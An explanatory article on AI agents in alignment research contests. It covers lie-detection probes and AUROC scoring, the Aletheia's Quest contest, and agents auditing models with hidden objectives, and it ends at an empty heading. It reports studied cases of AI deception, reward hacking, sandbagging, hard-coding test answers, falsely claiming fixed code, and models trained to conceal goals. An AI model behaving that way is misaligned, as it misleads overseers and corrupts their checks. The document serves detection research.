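# AI Agents as Participants in Alignment Research Competitions and Challenges

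## Research contests, coding agents and how entries are scored

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to notice when they don't. Some of this research now takes the form of contests and scored challenges. An organiser sets a problem, such as telling a language model's lies from its honest statements, entrants build methods for solving it, and a program scores their submissions. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and continues over many steps with little or no human input. Coding agents do much of the work in these contests, and some enter without a human team.

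Contests suit coding agents because every attempt gets a score. An agent can make a small change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat, which engineers call hill-climbing. This requires an outcome-gradable task, meaning one whose result a program can grade without expert judgement. Much alignment research isn't like that; for example, there is no automatic score for whether a research question was worth asking.

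Automated entrants raise four questions. How good is the agents' work, particularly outside the test they tuned it on? How do they game scores? Who should get the credit for an entry that software mostly built? And which contest rules have to change, given that organisers wrote them for people with limited time and patience?

### What a contest consists of

A typical contest has five parts. The task defines what an entry must do. In lie detection, for example, an entry takes in a conversation and returns a number, which is higher when the last statement looks more like a lie. The development data are examples with correct answers, which entrants may use however they like. The metric is the rule for turning an entry's outputs into one score. The leaderboard ranks everyone's scores and changes as new entries arrive. The final hidden test uses held-out data, which entrants never see.

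The leaderboard and the final test are separate because entrants can submit repeatedly. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, divides its test data in two. Kaggle uses one part to score entries on the public leaderboard during the contest and the other to rank them after it closes. Entrants can tune their methods to the public part because they keep seeing their scores on it, but they get no such feedback from the other part.

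How much the final test shows about an entry depends on where the test data come from. If the organiser splits one dataset at random, the hidden half resembles the visible half, and the final test mainly removes score gains that came from luck or over-tuning. If the organiser collects new data of a different kind, as Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) did for lie detection, an entry also has to work on kinds of cases its builders didn't have.

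### Three ways for an agent to take part

Many agents serve as tools for a human team. People choose the ideas and decide what to submit, while agents write the code and run the experiments, often several at a time. A person can therefore check whether a gain in score makes sense before the next attempt.

When an agent enters a contest alone, someone gives it the rules, the development data and a way to submit, then leaves it to work on its own. If the agent is working on an alignment problem and proposes, runs and analyses its own experiments, it is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR).

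An operator can also run a fleet of agents that work on one problem in parallel and share findings through a message board or a common store of code. Each agent can build on what the others discover, which speeds up the search. Sharing probably also makes the entries more alike, which limits how much luck can raise the best score.

The line between a human team using AI tools and an agent competing alone is not sharp. A project in which a researcher types two sentences of direction a day could honestly be described as either.

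### Lie detectors, probes and model organisms

Lie detection suits contests because every statement in a dataset can be labeled as a lie or as honest, and a program can check entries against the labels. A lie detector scores how likely it is that a model's statement contradicts what the model believes. A wrong date is a mistake rather than a lie if the model never learned the right one. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for proposals to build datasets of lies, gives the example of a model that is shown failed test results but writes that it fixed the code and that the code now runs.

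Dataset builders can't look up a model's beliefs, so they infer them, usually by asking the same question in neutral settings and checking that the answers agree. This method is less reliable than it sounds. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 re-examine their candidate lies with all the background information, and about a quarter of the labels changed. They still think a reliable detector would be worth having because it would make misbehaviour harder to hide, though a model can conceal a good deal without saying anything false.

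Black-box methods use only a model's text. One gives the conversation to a second model and asks whether the last reply is honest. Another supplies the opening words of the suspect model's reply and looks at how the model continues. White-box methods also read the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) orders the levels of access from black-box to white-box: the reply text, then the probabilities the model gave to its own words, then the network's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

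The most common white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that detects a property such as dishonesty from a model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. To build a simple probe, a researcher runs a batch of known lies and a batch of known honest replies through the model and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the honest average from the lying average gives a direction. The probe then scores any new reply by how far its activations lie along that direction. The direction captures whatever differed between the two batches, which may not be lying.

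Researchers also need models with known faults to check whether a detection method finds them. A model deliberately trained to have such a fault is called a model organism, a term from biology. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of deferring to users. They also trained the models not to confess when asked.

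A model organism can misbehave without lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to call the sky green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may say the words by reflex. The researchers surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 model organisms in which the belief appears in the model's written reasoning. One of these models concludes in its reasoning that the user is female, uses feminine endings when it translates her sentence into French, and denies having any idea of her gender when she asks.

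### AUROC, worked by hand

A contest needs one number to sum up how good a detector's scores are. The usual choice is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest statements scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest statement.

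| | Honest, 0.6 | Honest, 0.3 | Honest, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lie, 0.9** | lie higher | lie higher | lie higher |
| **Lie, 0.7** | lie higher | lie higher | lie higher |
| **Lie, 0.4** | honest higher | lie higher | lie higher |

The lie has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank honest statements above lies.

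The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and calculating that area gives the same answer. Statements scoring above a cut-off are flagged, and the curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest statements wrongly flagged as the cut-off falls from 1 to 0. In the example, the curve reaches two thirds of the lies before any honest statement is flagged, and all of them once a third of the honest statements are flagged. The area is (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1) = 8/9.

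Plain accuracy depends on the cut-off. At 0.5, this detector catches two lies, misses one and flags one honest statement, so it is right on four statements out of six. If all its scores were halved, it would flag nothing and its accuracy would drop to three out of six. AUROC would stay at 8/9 because the ranking of the statements would not change, and Hopkins and colleagues chose it for this reason. Some contests instead use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements not flagged. It suits datasets in which one label is much more common than the other, but it still needs a cut-off.

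AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. With the cut-off set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. For a company that has to check millions of mostly honest messages, these two detection rates matter more than the AUROC.

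A high AUROC on familiar data is also a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar data. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on one type of lie, in which the model was instructed to deceive, and got an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of that type. On types that were not in the training data, the average was 0.67, and adding training examples often made it slightly worse. Hopkins and colleagues trained whole models as detectors and saw a similar drop, from 0.95 to between 0.70 and 0.75. Different types of lie may not have enough in common for one detector to work on all of them. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108.

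Results on model organisms conflict. Cooney and colleagues found that their probes and their probability-based detector had balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of about 0.91 for its probe over eight model organisms. The two works use different organisms and metrics, so the gap is hard to interpret. Even so, a contest organiser can conclude that a final test containing only familiar lies would overstate how well most entries perform.

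### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and distinguishes two forms of reward hacking. In the first, a system does what the task literally specifies but not what its designers intended. For example, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cupboards. In the second, a system may get past limits that its designers thought they had set.

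Both forms can occur in contests. Suppose the lies in a dataset happen to be shorter than the honest replies. A detector that only counts words would score well without detecting lying itself. Its builder might not realise this, since hill-climbing keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone knows why it works. An entry that copies the answer file from the scoring machine has broken a limit, and few people would defend it.

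Score re-rolling, which some sources call lottery-farming, means resubmitting nearly the same entry many times until chance produces a higher score. It is harder to classify because no single submission need break a rule. People have always been able to do it, but it is tedious, and an agent can do it all night for the price of the computing time.

### How far luck can carry an entry

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Take a detector with a true accuracy of 0.85, meaning that it would be right 85 percent of the time on an endless supply of statements, and test it on 400 rows. On average it gets 340 right. Any particular 400 rows will be a little kinder or harsher than average, and the standard error, the typical size of that fluctuation, is

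√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.018,

or about seven rows.

If someone submits 150 detectors, each with a true accuracy of exactly 0.85 and errors independent of the others', the highest of the 150 scores will tend to be about 2.5 standard errors, or roughly 0.045, above the true accuracy. The leaderboard will then show a top score of about 0.895, which is eighteen more correct rows than expected at 0.85, even though no detector is better than the others.

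Most of that gain comes early: twenty tries yield about 0.03, and a thousand yield only about 0.055. Enlarging the test set helps more, since four times as many rows halve the gain from luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, when entries don't depend on earlier scores, the error grows in proportion to √(log k / n) for k entries and n rows.

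The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work here, and for re-rolling it is false. Near-identical entries make the same errors on the same rows, so when the test set is kind to one it is kind to all of them, and picking the best adds little. If the scores of any two entries have a correlation of ρ, the gain from picking the best shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the 0.045 becomes about 0.014. Identical outputs gain nothing at all. (Identical code can still gain a little if it contains randomness, for instance because it samples text from a model.)

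Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated the correction needed when companies test several versions of a model in private and publish the best. Under their assumptions, 27 related versions need the same correction as somewhere between 5 and 19 independent ones. They also warn about averaging several datasets. In one family of sibling models, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, but only 0.46 for the averaged score that would decide the ranking. The smaller of the two datasets produced 91 percent of the chance variation in that average, and the siblings agreed much less on it. In a contest scored this way, chance can therefore have a fair amount of influence on the ranking even when entries look nearly identical question by question.

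Luck can inflate a leaderboard's top score even when nobody misbehaves. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which then ranked 173 models on 500 programming tasks. They estimate that the leading score of 79.2 percent was 0.9 points too high, purely because picking the highest score tends to pick a model that the sample of tasks happened to favour. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

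The discussion so far assumes that entries are fixed in advance. Hill-climbing is worse because each score shapes the next entry. In a contest where entrants submit a list of answers, someone could flip ten answers at random, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. The list would gradually move towards the hidden labels, even though the entrant had not built a detector. Contests that run the entrant's program on hidden rows leak information more slowly, but entrants can still learn something from each score about which settings suit those particular rows. A fixed test set therefore becomes less reliable with reuse, and statisticians have worked out formal limits on how much it can be reused.

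Test sets have lasted better in practice than the theory suggested. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little sign of serious over-tuning. Part of the reason is that entries are similar. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds a social reason: researchers tend to publish only when they see a significant improvement, so others don't build on small gains that came from luck.

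This reassurance may not extend to agents. Similarity should still help, perhaps more than before if many agents run on the same underlying model. But the publishing habit may not carry over, because an agent told to climb a leaderboard can build on every gain of a thousandth. And Kaggle's good record comes from contests where, as Blum and Hardt note, the company limited how often people could resubmit.

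## Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest worked with coding agents

Aletheia's Quest was a month-long contest in July 2026 to build lie detectors for language models. Cadenza Labs, a group that studies AI lie detection, ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers run large models remotely and read their internals. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led both leaderboards for most of the month and later published a detailed account of how two of its researchers worked with coding agents.

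### Rules and data

Nine teams built datasets of lies before the contest. Entrants then built detectors without seeing the datasets that would decide the final ranking. Cadenza Labs offered each dataset team a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 for a dataset that met an agreed specification. Entrants competed for a pool of $50,000 and kept authorship credit for their work. The top ten entries in each track won prizes if they beat the organisers' baseline methods, and weekly leaders, novelty and scalability had separate awards.

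The organisers counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, a definition they took from Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of labelled lies. EleutherAI objects that lying, in the ordinary sense, also requires an intention to mislead. In one reply in Liars' Bench, a model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie under the definition, even though it wouldn't mislead anyone.

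The suspect models came from three families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super) and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some were ordinary released models. Others were model organisms that their builders had fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their styles of lying varied widely. One organism just answered "False", while another called Somalia a delicious type of pasta.

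In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect model more questions, and consult a trusted judge, the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities. Detectors had no internet access and could not call outside models. They had 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 rows, an average of 4.5 seconds per row. Teams could submit a new detector every half hour.

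The organisers ranked the leaderboard by balanced accuracy for three weeks, then switched to AUROC, which Cadenza Labs had announced before the start as the measure for the final ranking. The switch made part of the contest much easier. The organisers' strongest baseline was a language model that judges each conversation. On Iris, one of the two leaderboard datasets, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.821 but an AUROC of 0.961. It already ranked nearly all the lies above the honest replies, and only its cut-off for calling a reply a lie was poor.

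Thirty teams signed up, but only three submitted anything in the first week, and 19 had by the end. EleutherAI's researchers found the contest lonely because teams had no reason to talk to each other. They say they learned more from one short exchange with a rival team afterwards than from the last two weeks of the contest. They suggest two-week rounds, with winning methods made public after each.

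### Two researchers and their agents

Over about a month, the two researchers and their agents built around 290 detector modules and tested them on 27 evaluation datasets. The agents worked in parallel, wrote much of the code and ran many of the experiments.

Human researchers directed this work. They broke the problem into small questions and wrote down hypotheses before testing them. Most of their leaderboard submissions tested a hypothesis, and they did not expect those entries to score especially well. They used informative results to revise their leading method.

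A shared codebase gave all the agents the same interfaces, context and constraints, but the two researchers kept separate lines of research so that they wouldn't settle on the same approach too early. When one line produced something useful, its owner posted the result and the code in a chat channel, where the other researcher's agents could inspect, reproduce or reuse them. The researchers submitted the better line to the leaderboard and then tried to beat its score.

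This is hill-climbing with people choosing the steps, and after a while the leaderboard was no longer much help in choosing them. Two entries could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC and behave very differently on a new type of lie. The team therefore built its own test, the gauntlet, from published benchmarks and new cases. Its 28 datasets and 6,168 rows cover factual lies, feigned ignorance, secret keeping, deliberate underperformance and concealment by agents, among other things. The ease of running experiments probably made such a test more necessary, since a team that tries 290 modules has many chances to pick one that merely suits the leaderboard data.

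It is hard to say how much the agents helped. EleutherAI did not compare its progress with what two people could have done alone, and the contest doesn't allow a clear comparison between teams. Agents aren't mentioned in the detector code published by another entrant, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, or in EleutherAI's short description of the entry that overtook its own.

### How the detector works

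EleutherAI's black-box detector runs the trusted judge four times on each conversation. In one reply from the development data, a model organism denies that Fiji is a country and calls it a brand of bottled water. The detector would handle it like this:

1. It covers the reply with a placeholder and has the judge answer the user's question from its own knowledge. The judge would presumably answer that Fiji is a country.
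2. It uncovers the reply and has the judge restate it as a numbered list of factual claims, without persona, emphasis or hedging, and without evaluating them. The list would have two items: Fiji is not a country, and Fiji is a brand of bottled water.
3. It has the judge choose between A, honest, and B, deceptive. The instructions tell the judge to use its own knowledge and to call a reply deceptive if even one claim is confident and false, or if the reply denies knowledge that the model clearly has.
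4. It repeats the choice with the two options in the opposite order, to cancel any preference for whichever comes first.

The third step applies the contest's definition of a lie loosely. A confident false claim is a lie only if the suspect model knows it is false, and the judge cannot check that directly. The method works as long as the suspect knows roughly what the judge knows.

The white-box version keeps all of this and adds a self-evaluation. The suspect model reads its own conversation, presented as a third party's under audit, and answers whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The detector compares the model's probabilities for "no" and "yes" and gives this signal the same weight as the judge's verdict.

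The researchers also built a linear probe for each model family from lies and honest replies that the model had given under the same instruction to lie. This was sensible, because a probe built from instructed lies and ordinary honest replies may detect only the instruction. The researchers still had little trust in the probe, so it affects the score only if the conversation includes tool use and the judge finds no factual claims to check.

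### Scores on the leaderboard

In the first week, a team called yy submitted a black-box detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. EleutherAI's was 0.71, and no white-box entry matched yy's. The organisers later disqualified yy's entry because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. By then, the entry had led EleutherAI to concentrate on black-box methods. The team's best balanced accuracy rose to 0.87 by the end of the second week, after 26 submissions, and to 0.890 in the third.

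EleutherAI finished with a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the black-box leaderboard and 0.945 on the white-box one. On the last day, SAIN Groningen overtook it on both, with about 0.95 and 0.97. SAIN's detector needed only a single pass through a model and ran in about 15 minutes. The team had fine-tuned the model with LoRA and distillation (training a model to imitate another's outputs) and had put a lot of work into the prompt.

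These averages combine two very different datasets. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the three model families.

| | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The baseline left almost nothing to gain on Iris, which EleutherAI calls trivial. On Notus, the baseline was barely better than guessing, and nearly all of the black-box improvement came on that dataset. An entry from the second week already scored 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus, an average of 0.928, and the team spent the rest of the month working on the last 0.02 of improvement.

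Luck is a poor explanation for SAIN's lead of 0.025. If each combination of model and dataset had 400 rows, half of them lies, the standard error of EleutherAI's white-box average would be about 0.005. A gap of a few thousandths would then mean very little, but SAIN's lead is about five standard errors. A team that submitted 48 equally good, unrelated detectors in a day could expect luck to add only about 0.011 to its best score. Over-tuning is harder to rule out, because SAIN reached its final score through a rapid series of small improvements on the last day.

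The organisers wanted to know how much white-box access adds to black-box methods. On the leaderboard, it added about 0.02 for both teams. EleutherAI's gain on Notus came mostly from Qwen, where AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.932. AUROC rose by 0.012 with Gemma and fell by 0.018 with Nemotron. This fits the team's observation that Qwen 3.5 27B was good at judging its own conversations when they were presented as another model's, and that this technique didn't carry over to the other two families.

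White-box entries did not always use the suspect's internals. Team JSR trained a probe only on activations from layer 23 of the trusted judge, taken while the judge processed the conversation. EleutherAI suspects that most of the strong white-box entries were black-box detectors with some internal signal added.

### The hidden test

The final ranking used ten new datasets. EleutherAI wrote its account before the organisers announced the results, but Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compare their own detectors with the 30 published entries. They could run their detectors on eight of the ten datasets, and the top entry averaged 0.868 over those eight, about a tenth below SAIN's leaderboard score. They don't name the team that won the white-box track, but they describe its method, in which the suspect model judges its own transcript.

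Scores again varied widely across datasets. On two datasets about a model that conceals the user's gender, the best white-box entries scored about 0.99. The best score on Echoblast, another model organism, was 0.865. On a dataset named after Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which players bluff about their secret roles, no white-box entry scored above 0.610. Al Zami and colleagues also tested 1,000 random directions in the suspect model's activations as probes, and the top 2.5 percent scored at least 0.625 on that dataset.

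Plain probes did better here than EleutherAI's experience would suggest. Al Zami and colleagues used a standard method to train a probe on pairs of statements that a model had made under honest and deceptive instructions, and read it at the model's middle layer. It averaged 0.784, enough for fifth place among the 30 entries. They had fixed their protocol before reading any test rows. Their preferred detector, which needs no labelled lies, averaged 0.657 and would have come sixteenth.

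There are two reasons to doubt these results. The organisers fixed a fault in the contest's starter code on 22 July, and Al Zami and colleagues could not establish whether the official white-box runs had applied the adapters of the Qwen organisms. If they had not, the detectors in those runs were reading an ordinary Qwen model as it processed text from the lying model, and would have missed any trace of the lie that existed only in the fine-tuned model. Some of the test material may also have been less new than intended. Judging by their names and sizes, several of the hidden datasets are closely related to the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues had released in June, and EleutherAI had put examples from that release into its gauntlet.

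### Probes that inverted

During the contest, EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, most of them on the organisers' development data. A probe typically did well on that data but scored at or below chance on the leaderboard. Afterwards, the researchers ran five probes through the gauntlet. Each did very well on some datasets but inverted on at least one, giving honest replies higher lie scores than lies by more than chance would explain.

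The organisers' baseline probes were just as erratic. One reads the suspect's activations after a follow-up question about whether it has been deceptive. On Iris it scored 0.989 with Qwen and 0.479 with Nemotron. A probe built with Cooney and colleagues' method, which asks the suspect "did you lie?", scored 0.854 with Qwen and 0.338 with Gemma.

Reversing the probe's sign would turn a score of 0.338 into 0.662, so the activations do contain some information about lying. But nobody can know which sign to use on a new kind of lie without labelled examples of it. EleutherAI concludes that its probes found real signals whose meaning depends on the setting.

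Al Zami and colleagues show how this can happen. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference in average activations between the two as a lie direction. They tested one version, built from characters who pretend not to know things, on conversations in which Llama 3.3 70B either denied or admitted knowing the answers to hazardous questions. With a cut-off that flags 1 percent of ordinary replies, it caught 88 percent of the lies. But it also flagged 95 percent of the honest denials and almost none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting very little besides the words "I do not know".

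EleutherAI would now try several narrow probes, each for a single property such as terseness, factual error or a change of mind halfway through, and use their readings to choose a detector for each statement. This fits Natarajan and colleagues' finding that using the best probe for each type of deception improves detection much more than using a universal probe.

### Judges that knew the answer

Black-box judges had a flaw that is harder to notice because it raises the score. If a suspect model says only that it doesn't know, a judge shouldn't be able to tell from the transcript whether that is true. EleutherAI built a dataset to test whether judges could tell anyway.

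The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each. They kept 60 questions that it answered correctly every time and 60 that it got wrong every time. They then paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie for the questions the model had answered correctly and true for the rest.

Three judges from different model families reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical. The researchers then removed the reply and found that whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question correctly was enough to predict the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions that the judge could answer equally well, chance could explain any remaining separation. The judges were evidently using their own ability to answer a question to estimate whether Gemma could answer it. When either the judge or the suspect couldn't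 answer a question, the other also failed about 96 percent of the time, against a base rate of roughly 23 percent.

Whether this shortcut is cheating depends on what the detector is for. A company that wants to catch a chatbot's false claims about geography may not care how the judge does it. But a model's hidden goal, or what it did an hour ago, isn't in the judge's training data, so the shortcut doesn't help detect lies about either. A suspect that knows much more than its judge would also be a problem. The contest's leaderboard didn't test these cases much, because most of its lies concerned general knowledge. EleutherAI's own detector depends on the shortcut, since its first step is to have the judge answer the question.

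White-box methods may have the same problem. Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test on 190 replies from Llama, all worded "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies. They built a direction from the difference in activations between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. It separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793, while 97.5 percent of random directions stayed below 0.733. The direction may track what the model knows, but the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so it may partly reflect the questions themselves. They say they haven't established which. A text-only judge with good general knowledge might do about as well, based on EleutherAI's figure of 0.82, though the models and questions were different.

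Working with coding agents gave EleutherAI's researchers another reason for doubt. In a long research task, an agent can mislead by leaving out a result or weighing the evidence selectively, without making any false claim that a judge could check. Dataset builders would struggle to label such cases, and a detector that checks claims one by one would probably miss them.

### Why lie detectors generalise poorly

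Two studies from the same summer found similar failures under more controlled conditions. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute first tested four detectors on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that they had instructed to lie about trivia. All four detectors did better on more capable models, but instructed lying is only part of the problem.

The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on the 13 model organisms, whose lies came from training. The researchers' own "did you lie?" probe was the best of these. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The researchers point out that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because they had selected organisms whose hidden beliefs were visible in the reasoning.

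The contest also suggests that a suspect's reasoning helps detect lies. The starter code discarded that reasoning, and Al Zami and colleagues did the same in their main test. When they kept it, their preferred detector's score rose from 0.657 to 0.758. The simpler version without the knowledge direction rose from 0.705 to 0.799, a score that would have placed it third. Reasoning is useful only while models write it out honestly, and an organisation can't count on that in a model it already suspects.

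Cooney and colleagues also describe a circularity that affects any contest of this kind. To label a statement as a lie, a dataset builder has to show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Datasets can therefore include only lies that somebody already knows how to detect, and a model that hid its belief in every setting would never appear in the test data. EleutherAI suggests a related reason for the strength of black-box methods. With present labelling, it may be impossible to build a reliable dataset of lies that only a model's internals could reveal.

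Hopkins and colleagues tested whether training helps. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model was threatened with shutdown if it played too well. In another, a star marked the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model chose that answer, then justified the choice without mentioning the star. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

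The detectors did poorly on new types of deception overall, but training on one type helped with another when the conversations looked similar. Training on models that falsely denied being able to draw pictures out of text characters helped the detectors identify models that deliberately played bad chess, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Mixing more datasets into the training didn't help with new types, and most of the improvement on familiar types came within the first 400 examples.

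Hopkins and colleagues suggest three possible causes. A model may have no access to the reasons for its own answers, in which case the model that followed the star made up an explanation and wasn't concealing anything. Some supposed lies may be reflexes; in one setting, 46 percent of the labels changed on a second check. A model playing a press officer may believe what it says while in the role. In all three cases, a detector can score well by learning what the setting looks like, because the labels don't correspond to anything more consistent than the setting.

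This makes SAIN's success on the leaderboard look less secure, since its detector was a fine-tuned model and the leaderboard data stayed the same all month. Simple prompting did surprisingly well by comparison. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those they fine-tuned, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 just by answering questions about whether it had lied. Models of all sizes did better when asked about another AI's conversation. The contest results were similar, with a baseline using plain self-evaluation scoring 0.513 on the leaderboard, close to guessing, while EleutherAI's third-person version was highly effective with Qwen. Self-judgement won the white-box track on the hidden test.

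Trained detectors may still be worth pursuing. *Telling FIBS* tested a probe on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and reports a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on questions about which country a city is in, while the newer probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different honest replies and the newer results cover only one of the two base models. But the difference is large, which suggests that Cooney and colleagues' probe failed partly because its training data were so narrow. Hopkins and colleagues found no such benefit from variety, though they had far fewer types of lie to train on and used LoRA fine-tuning rather than a probe.

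## Agents in the alignment auditing game

Unlike entrants in Aletheia's Quest, someone who audits a new model before release usually doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. The auditing game tests this more open search. One team trains a hidden goal into a model, and other teams have to find out what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports the results of a game between human teams. By July, Anthropic's researchers had agents auditing the same model.

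### The human teams

The hidden goal involved reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a reply. Developers use them to train chat models to write replies that score well. If a reward model has odd biases, the chat model can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's red team, which planted the goal, wanted a model that did so knowingly.

Researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They trained a Claude model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a software vendor's account of the research, reports that the model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. It had apparently learned to seek high scores from reward models in general. This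 goal also gave the model a reason for secrecy, because one listed bias was that reward models give very low scores to replies that admit such flaws.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it. The winning teams used several methods, but they succeeded by finding the invented documents in the training data.

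Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the model's goal was certainly hard to find from outside. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and tried two black-box methods. They had the model write the user's next message, and they had it complete a sentence about why the assistant behaved strangely. Both methods revealed the goal very rarely, if at all. On the original model, the same methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples.

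### Three agents

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an agent afresh as often as they like and so measure how much each tool helps. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built for different parts of an audit.

The investigator does roughly what the human teams did. It can chat with the model, write the opening words of the model's replies, search the training data and keep notes in a file. It can also use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can roughly label. In the original game, it found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions and often fixated on its early ideas. The researchers then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent build on their findings,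 which raised the success rate to 42 percent.

Boyer (2025) reports in reading-group notes on the study that this pooling agent started from ten randomly chosen reports and that each investigation took three to eight hours. If 13 percent of reports contained the right answer, a batch of ten would include at least one correct report about 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The pooling agent succeeded much less often than that, so in many runs it probably received the right answer but did not choose it.

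The evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour from a written description. It writes the questions and the code, runs the test and analyses the results. To check its work, the researchers made ten "quirky" models by adding an instruction to misbehave to each model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The agent's tests distinguished quirky models from normal ones in 88 percent of runs. Most failures involved three quirks: self-promotion, hard-coding the answers to programming tests, and research sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work on AI research). Boyer adds that the tests often had too many metrics and too few samples, and that giving the agent an example of the bad behaviour made its results worse.

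The breadth-first red-teaming agent looks for anything concerning. It had 255 starting ideas and tried each one twice. It could invent system prompts and fictional tools, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. A filter then kept the 60 most concerning of the 510 conversations. The agent found seven of the ten quirks, though a person still has to read the transcripts it produces. It also matched the tone of one quirky model, which became peppier as conversations went on.

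This test was easier than a real audit in one respect. Boyer notes that the red-teaming agent sometimes worked out what was wrong from the quirky model's system prompt, where a natural fault wouldn't be written. The investigator, limited to chat, also found seven quirks. Both agents missed hard-coding and research sandbagging, and a reader of the researchers' forum post asked why the failures included such dangerous behaviours. A likely reason the agents missed hard-coding is that their programming problems were not very hard, so the model could solve them without faking a solution.

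### One winning investigation

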